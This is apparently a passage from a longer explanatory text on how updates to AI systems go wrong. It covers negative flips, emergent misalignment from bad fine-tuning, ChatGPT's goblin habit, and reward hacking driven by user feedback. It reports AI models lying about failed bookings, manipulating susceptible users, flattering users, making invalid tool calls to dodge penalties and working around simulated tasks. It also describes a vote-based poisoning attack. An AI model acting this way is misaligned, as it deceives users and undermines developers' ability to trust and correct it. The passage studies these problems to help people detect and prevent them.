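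These networks were trained separately from scratch, so they probably differ more than consecutive versions of a system that gets small updates. But a small update can also flip an answer that the old version only just got right. If a spam filter marks messages that score above 0.5, it will let through a spam message whose score falls from 0.52 to 0.49, but still catch one whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.92. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) makes the same argument about margins, the distance between a score and the threshold where the answer changes.

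Newer models still have this problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1, but it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older model had judged correctly. With different instructions, the rate of new errors was much higher in nearly every model family. Upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 introduced errors in 6.7% of the cases that the older model had judged correctly, but switching back would have introduced errors in 21.8% of the cases that Llama 3.1 had judged correctly.

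There is also no reliable way to tell which answers an update will make worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in six language-model updates on six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better for code and harder mathematics. Combining the signals rarely beat the best single one.

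Developers can reduce negative flips by penalising the new model for departing from the old one where the old one was right. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of all images, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut them further, to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many weights. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) used a related method to reduce negative flips in language models by up to 40%. They also argue that a change from one wrong answer to another is a problem for users, because people learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes.

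Penalties of this kind keep the new model close to the old one, and at the extreme they prevent any update. Averaging does not do this, but it still left some new errors, so a company that wants the benefits of new data has to accept a few. An update gate can at least count them if it compares the two versions case by case.

### Emergent misalignment

Forgetting and negative flips mostly look like ordinary mistakes, but in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security holes. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned"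 means roughly that a model's behaviour conflicts with human values and its developers' intentions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not change in this way. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained models by rewarding wrong answers instead of giving them example answers.

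The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions picked for showing interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) put the same eight questions to four models before and after training on code, with GPT-4o scoring the answers from 0 to 100.

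| Model | Alignment score before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion weights) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion weights) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Qwen3 lost 32 points after training on insecure code and 11 after training on secure code, so about a third of the first drop may be unrelated to the security holes. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore count only the difference between the two drops. By that measure, two of the 12 open models they tested showed the effect in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two models that showed it in both runs each had over 200 billion weights.

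However, small models can also become misaligned. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, alignment fell in all 12 models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained a model with only 3 billion weights on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. On questions outside those fields, 26.8% of its answers were misaligned after the medical training, 34.5% after the financial training and 27.3% after the sports training. The medical result is less surprising than the one with code, because a model that learns to endanger patients has already learned something about harming people.

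The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes bad answers more likely, and an easy way to do that is to strengthen a villainous character, which then appears in other conversations too. In the one-step formula, insecure code and advice to rob a bank overlap because both depend on weights that represent this character.

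Wang and colleagues found good evidence for this. They identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is strongest when the model processes the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with single features in four open models, producing misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web text about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted such a pattern before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes the pattern less likely to be a by-product of that training.

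Costa and Vicente think the model may also get worse at keeping characters distinct. They had GPT-4o answer a questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the share of answers at the extremes of the scale from 19% to 73%, though fine-tuning on secure code also raised it to 48%. None of the four models showed a detectable loss on a standard knowledge test, so a company that checked only general ability could miss the change.

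Another possibility is that the model forgets its safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this. The fine-tuned models tended to score badly on the same questions as the model had before its safety training, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.3. Wang and colleagues' results also count against forgetting as a full explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became just as misaligned as the ordinary one.

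Schreiber and Goldstein attribute much of the misalignment to training for too long. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment was detectable. Stopping early avoided misalignment in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Training GPT-4o with a much smaller step size removed 76.5% of the misalignment. These results don't explain why the misalignment takes the form it does, and early stopping never worked as well against the direct effects of the medical data. But they show that the side effects of an update depend on how developers train the model as well as on the data.

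It is also unclear how easily the damage can be undone. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI removed nearly all the misalignment by training on 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an equally quick recovery with financial advice, but their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They used a different model and different data, so this doesn't refute the OpenAI result, but it is a reason not to count on a quick repair.

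Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data that another AI model had written, which is very different from what users normally supply. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. With ordinary human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that training on the most downvoted chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site caused broad misalignment, and that training on the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser extent.

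Zhang and colleagues also used a model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning to predict its later scores, accounting for 20 to 50% of the variation across questions. These predictions are useful for deciding what to test, but they leave at least half of the variation unexplained.

### Where the goblins came from

A harmless example from ChatGPT shows how widely a small preference can spread. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become too familiar with them. OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain this, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" several times asked for those words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming at the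 time.

Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including a "Nerdy" one, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblins were mentioned about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

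The instructions were only part of the cause. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When its staff compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", they found that the signal tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The developers had meant to reward playfulness, but they had unintentionally rewarded a particular kind of metaphor too. User ratings can also serve as a reward signal, with the same risk.

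The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. The two settings share their weights, so the one-step formula predicts this if their gradients overlap. OpenAI infers that the habit spread from the Nerdy training, which seems very likely, though it doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to confirm this.

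OpenAI then reused the model's own answers as training data, which gave the habit another way to spread. Some of the well-scored answers mentioned goblins, so training on them made goblins more likely, and the next batch of answers could mention them more. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It also found unexplained overuse of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

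OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy instructions. So OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, that discourages mentions of goblins. The instruction does not change the model's weights, and users can remove it with a command that OpenAI has published.

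## Chatbots and coding assistants trained on user reactions

OpenAI's staff designed the reward that made ChatGPT mention goblins so often. A company can also base the reward on users' reactions, such as thumbs-ups, annoyed follow-up messages or suggested code that a programmer keeps. This data is cheap to collect, and it comes from the people the product is meant to serve. But it records whether users approved of an answer, and people sometimes approve of answers that are wrong or bad for them.

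### From a heart emoji to a reward signal

Training needs scores for answers that no user has seen, so companies train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how users would react. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance of a heart from the answer and the conversation before it. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users actually gave.

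The researchers then trained three chatbots and tested them on live traffic. The chatbots differed only in how much weight their training gave to users' heart reactions, while the rewards for helpfulness and safety stayed fixed.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
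| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows a case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal in a way that defeats its purpose. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to get one. The chatbot with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it offered little protection against appealing but false answers.

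In *CharacterFlywheel*, another Meta team (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes, but decided that neither prediction was safe to use as a direct reward. Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it after the final answer, so the thumbs-up prediction favoured long answers over questions. Users also gave a thumbs-up when saying thank you and good night, which rewarded flattery. The team used the predictions only to help choose training examples.

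Their twelfth version failed, although its main reward came from the judgements of trained annotators. On conversations from user traffic, the reward model scored the new version higher than the old one 70.7% of the time, when 50 to 65% was normal for a successful update. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

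In that case, a live test exposed the problem because people used the chatbot less. A live test can't expose a problem this way when people like the faulty behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests many adjustments to the training process separately, combines the promising ones in a single model, and tests that model before release. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

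Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The combined model also did well in most offline tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. OpenAI had discussed that risk before, but none of its release tests measured it. The company gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

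The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. To limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

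The explanation is less certain than the order of events. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. Individually harmless changes could combine this way. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 3 points below a frank one, and each of three changes moves the balance 1.2 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the flattering answer 1.8 points behind, and any two leave it 0.6 behind. All three put it 0.6 ahead, so training starts to favour it.

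But OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. The rollback withdrew every change at once, so it couldn't show which one was responsible. The episode shows that an update can pass a large company's offline tests and please its trial users while having a serious fault. It is weaker evidence that thumbs ratings caused the fault. Because it concerns one release, it also doesn't show a feedback loop building up over many versions.

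Other data moderately support the thumbs theory. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human preferences. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two answers, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time. The two tied on agreeableness the rest of the time. The gap was similar in a second collection, which used paid workers, but almost vanished in a third, which drew people from five countries to study differing values.

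Some of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. Agreement is more worrying when the user makes a moral or personal claim that the grader judged to be invalid. For these claims, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, but −2.3 points in the five-country collection. Whether and how much people reward flattery seems to depend on who they are and how they are asked. A thumbs-up button in a chat is closer to Chatbot Arena than to a study of values.

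### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Half a year before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how strongly training on approval could affect a model's behaviour. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the answers. In each round, the researchers selected the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations and trained the model to produce more like the former and fewer like the latter. The next round used the updated model.

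| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Travel booking | Not hearing about a booking error | Lie that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
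| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This is not very surprising, because the users all rewarded bad advice. In a second version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users did, but the model still learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

An invented example shows why such a small minority matters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. They approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 40% of the time. The other 980 approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of honest advice 70%.

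| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone honest advice | 69.4% |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 70.4% |

The third strategy always does best if the model can tell the two groups apart. Its advantage shrinks as the susceptible group gets smaller, but never reverses. In the experiment, each conversation came with a description of the user's character, which let the model tell the groups apart. The researchers got the same result when the descriptions didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible.

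Standard evaluations mostly failed to detect the manipulation. The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and when 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. These tests use general questions, which lack the cues that triggered the manipulation.

The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by mixing ordinary safety data into the training set. This improved the models' scores on the public tests but did little to stop the harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when the safety data made up as much as 75% of the set. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training helped more. In the booking setting, however, this filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, with questions such as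 "Are you sure you want to go?", and this behaviour is much harder to recognise as a fault.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that all their users were simulated and that some of the reactions are unrealistic, especially in the advice setting. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real people would reward similar answers. They also saw harmful behaviour emerge in a different family of models with up to 27 billion weights, so it is not limited to one small model.

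### Newer models and real ratings

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, repeated the idea with a more recent model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They gave the model summaries of each simulated user's past conversations, one of which revealed whether the user trusted AI uncritically. One user, for example, had asked the assistant to grade her students' papers without checking the results herself. Each user then asked about a delusion, such as whether the new streetlights were watching them. The reward was higher for agreeing with trusting users and for giving sceptical users sensible answers.

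The model learned to make this distinction through reward-based training, and the reasoning it wrote before answering rarely mentioned why it treated the two groups differently. Because the researchers designed the reward to reinforce this behaviour, the result is weak evidence of how often it would arise in a real product. It does suggest that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect such behaviour.

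A model may become misaligned even if its users never reward anything harmful. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues this for models trained repeatedly on their own output. It includes a set-up that continuously updates a model on feedback from simulated users who offer mild praise and accept refusals without complaint.

The best evidence from real users comes from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could give users false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. In one pattern, users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations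 sampled.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each of the three types, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement, often because they had come back to express regret.

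These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user might have liked some other part of it. Still, if users had noticed and disliked what was happening, their ratings should have been lower. A company that used the ratings as its only reward would be training its chatbot to produce more conversations like these.

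In practice, companies combine user ratings with other signals. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's own reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 artificial prompts chosen to elicit disempowering answers. Selecting the answer this model scored highest, from as many as 32 candidates, did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The extra signals had apparently removed most of the bias towards such answers in the raw ratings, but had not created a bias against them.

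Among the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Cursor's live training

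Coding seems better suited to learning from users, because code either works or it doesn't. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor updates Composer, its coding model, every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests for serious regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good. Cursor updates the model quickly so that the data comes from the version being trained. Older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

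In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but they could add up because each training cycle takes only five hours. The first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so they are less independent evidence than a later check of the code's quality would be.

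The training also produced two reward hacks. To edit code, Composer has to call tools that read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt scores an average of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, while an invalid call scores 0. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely without discouraging invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

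In the other, subtler hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are often useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

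Jackson and colleagues accept that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that it also makes hacks easier to detect. In a simulated environment, a model that hacks its reward gets a higher score, whereas real users who want working code complain, and each complaint serves as a bug report. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, gives another reason to prefer real use: a model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and then behaves differently in it.

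This argument has some merit, but as the Cursor team openly states, it holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want". That condition failed for both hacks in Cursor's own system. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call presumably noticed, but Cursor's pipeline discarded those examples. Programmers have little reason to complain about one unnecessary question, so that pattern became clear only from a chart of the editing rate.

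Developers can also catch such problems in simulated training. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* reports that a later version of Composer found ways around its simulated tasks, in one case by recovering a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache. Cursor found these tricks with monitoring tools, although there were no users to complain. In both kinds of training, it helped that someone was measuring something other than the reward.

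### Errors that users can see

The Claude ratings are a more serious problem for Cursor's argument because those users were satisfied. The two sets of evidence are compatible if users notice some kinds of error but tend to miss others.

Users are reliable judges of failures they can check on the spot, such as code that doesn't run. When Meta's characters answered Hindi speakers in English, Nie and colleagues found the failures in live conversations and trained the characters to avoid them, cutting the failure rate on a difficult test from 75% to 1.5%.

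Users are much worse at noticing what happens out of sight. In the booking experiment, the simulated users never saw the error message, so they approved of a false claim to have made a booking as much as a real booking. False beliefs are even harder to notice, because a person who has just accepted one feels informed. Most of the Claude users who acted on a false belief the chatbot had supported showed no regret.

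Feedback can also miss mistakes that users discover later. Users who sent a message written by Claude and regretted it could give the conversation a bad rating, but only if they came back to it. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough to discover that a program crashes, but a security hole may stay hidden for months, and by then Cursor has already counted the edit as a success. The company expects feedback to become clearer as its assistant takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work. This should help with mistakes that show up by the end of the task.

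Average ratings also hide harm to small groups, as shown by the experiment in which 2% of users were susceptible. Even if all of those users eventually noticed the harm and complained, the average would barely change. Some users also give deliberately misleading ratings because they want to change the model.

### Assistants that change through memory

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had seen stored memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

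Later measurements suggest a broader effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in which an invented user makes a doubtful claim, and gave them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user. Placing the profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the increase.

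Past conversations had a smaller effect. A long chat that reflected a user's personality raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the personality was another user's. An equally long series of questions about science, mathematics and coding lowered it by 1.45 points, and putting such a series between the profile and the message reduced the profile's effect to 3.87 points. The design of a memory system can therefore matter as much as what it stores. Right before a factual question may be the worst place to insert a user's profile.

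In SycoDrift, a test set from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, each model gets a fixed text and answers once, so despite its name the test doesn't track drift over time. In a real assistant, an answer could become part of the memory used for the next one. For example, a user mentions a suspicion about a colleague, the assistant stores it, a later answer treats it as background, and the user returns more convinced. The experiment supports one step of this loop, from stored profile to agreement, but doesn't show whether repeating the loop makes the effect grow, level off or fade.

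Real conversations give some idea of what repetition can do on a shorter timescale, as text builds up within a chat while the model's weights stay the same. Sharma and colleagues found that most conversations with a risk of false beliefs escalated, with users seeking confirmation, getting it and building on it. Conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts mostly stayed at the same level. So accumulation doesn't always lead to drift, and the user's role may be as important as the model's.

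Some systems rewrite their own instructions to get better results. Biddulph and Carroll tested this with an optimiser, a second language model that reads a batch of answers and their rewards and then revises the instructions. When the reward was flawed, the revised instructions came to include reward hacks, such as agreeing with users who trust AI. In most runs, the researchers had told the optimiser to look for hacks because the models they used seemed to avoid suggesting them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often this would happen unprompted.

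One large advantage of instructions over weights is that people can read them. When the optimised instructions led to frequent hacking, they usually described the hack in plain language, and deleting those passages reduced the hacking while keeping much of the legitimate improvement. Removing a habit from a network's weights is harder. But the language model that deleted the passages had been told which hack to look for, and in rare cases the instructions led to hacking indirectly, without describing it.

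## Users who steer a learning system on purpose

People who give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer usually mean only that they liked it, but other users act with the system's later behaviour in mind. Their reasons vary widely. A saboteur wants to make the system worse or get it to spread something false. A loan applicant who overstates their income wants a favourable decision, and doesn't care what the lender's model learns from the lie. A listener who skips a favourite song, for fear that the service will play nothing else, is trying to help the recommender. Members of an organised group change their data together to get a result that none of them could get alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of raising prices on ride-hailing platforms.

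These motives call for different responses, but they can look identical in a log. For example, a thousand people may add the same new song to their playlists because they love it or because they agreed to promote it.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the company had built many filters, tested Tay with varied groups of users, and expected it to improve by talking to more people. Microsoft already had a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users in China. But Tay soon posted racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company apologised, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted a "critical oversight". BBC's *Tay* pointed out that Microsoft didn't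 explain what the vulnerability was, and the company never published the full mechanism.

There is little evidence that Tay learned anything from Twitter users, who are usually said to have taught the chatbot to be racist in under 24 hours. In some cases people ordered it to repeat slurs word for word, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, and a program with fixed weights can do that. In an early statement quoted by DW, Microsoft described an effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which fits repetition at least as well as learning.

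Other offensive tweets were answers to questions. For example, Ingram (2016) reported in *Fortune* that Tay denied the Holocaust. Such answers may not have been repetition, but they may not have come from that day's conversations either. In *TayAndYou*, Smerity showed that one apparently witty reply duplicated a message from a month earlier, and argued that most of the replies that got attention were near copies of old text in the training data. If so, Tay was toxic before its release and may not have learned from Twitter users at all. Smerity had no access to the system, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Settling the matter would require asking Tay the same questions at launch and a day later, and Microsoft's account contains no such comparison.

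### What one user's votes can do

A laboratory study provides better evidence that users can change a chatbot for everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could write prompts and vote on the answers but could not write the answers or edit the training data. The attacker used prompts to draw out an unwanted answer and votes to reward it. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback, trained a 7-billion-weight model on the mixture, and then questioned the model without the attacker's prompts. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker.

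| What the attacker promoted | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | False answer rose from 5% to 65% | Little effect |
| False financial news | False answer rose from 34% to 81% | Little effect |
| Code that skips a security check | Insecure code rose to 53% | Insecure code in 60% of solutions |

As with emergent misalignment, a general test of knowledge gave almost no sign of the change.

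Ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 of the attacker's examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker's votes all push the answer the same way, while ordinary votes on things like recipes or poems barely affect it. A company therefore can't assume that a few hundred bad votes will have no effect among millions of good ones.

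The attack had much less effect on free answers, except for code. In a preliminary run where half of 10,000 examples came from the attacker, only 16% of free answers contained the unwanted content. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to shift a model towards something it can already do, such as writing sloppy code, than to replace what it has learned. They call the effect comparable under a second common training method, but their figures for it are far lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for free answers.

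A commercial chatbot is usually much larger than the model in these experiments, its makers combine votes with other reward signals, and they may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine. One account that voted hundreds of times on the same subject would also be easy to spot. The change persisted in the model's weights and affected other people's conversations, but the experiments did not follow it through later updates, which might have weakened it.

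### Listeners who train their own feed

Most deliberate steering is probably far more innocent. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player to test whether people change their behaviour to influence later recommendations. They recruited 750 participants and analysed data from 657. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. The player chose songs at random throughout, so any difference in behaviour between the groups had to come from what people believed.

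Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. The group without a hint fell in between. Participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but that doesn't easily explain why a hint about listening time reduced the use of buttons that weren't part of the hint.

Cen and colleagues told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people rated 3.6 more songs than the other half and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, as if hurrying to give the algorithm more information. If so, the hints should have affected them more than the others, but the researchers were surprised to find no strong sign of this. The participants may have relied on habits from other music services instead of working out the best response to this one.

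In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants reported clearly doing this on real platforms. Some kept several accounts for different moods, browsed in private mode, or ignored things they liked to avoid being shown too much of them. Self-reports are weaker evidence than the experiment, though the experiment was short and had no feedback loop.

This gives companies another reason to distrust logs collected under an earlier algorithm. If a service announced that it would now rely on listening time, and its users responded as these participants did, ratings would fall by 45% although nobody's taste had changed. A listener who hides a guilty pleasure also affects other people, because the shared model learns that someone with this history doesn't like that song. This error adds to exposure bias, and showing songs at random won't remove it.

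### Small groups acting together

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, proposed a model of users who coordinate. A fraction $\alpha$ of the population joins a group and changes its data according to a plan, so the company trains on the mixture

$$P = \alpha P^* + (1-\alpha)P_0,$$

where $P^*$ is the group's data and $P_0$ is everyone else's. One possible plan is to attach a signal, such as a rare word in a profile, to the label that the group wants the model to predict.

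In a simple case, the group only has to outnumber the outsiders who share its signal. Suppose the model predicts whichever label is most common among profiles with the signal, and that a fraction $q$ of people outside the group already have the signal, always with a different label. The group succeeds if its share of the population, $\alpha$, is greater than $(1-\alpha)q$. If one outsider in 1,000 has the signal, a group of 0.1% of the population is enough. If half of them have it, the group needs more than a third of the population. The model's predictions for profiles without the signal stay the same.

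Hardt and colleagues conclude that groups of "exceedingly small fractional size" can have significant control over a platform's algorithm. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*, experiments with language models on freelancers' résumés confirmed the theory's prediction that a group's success grows rapidly as more people participate.

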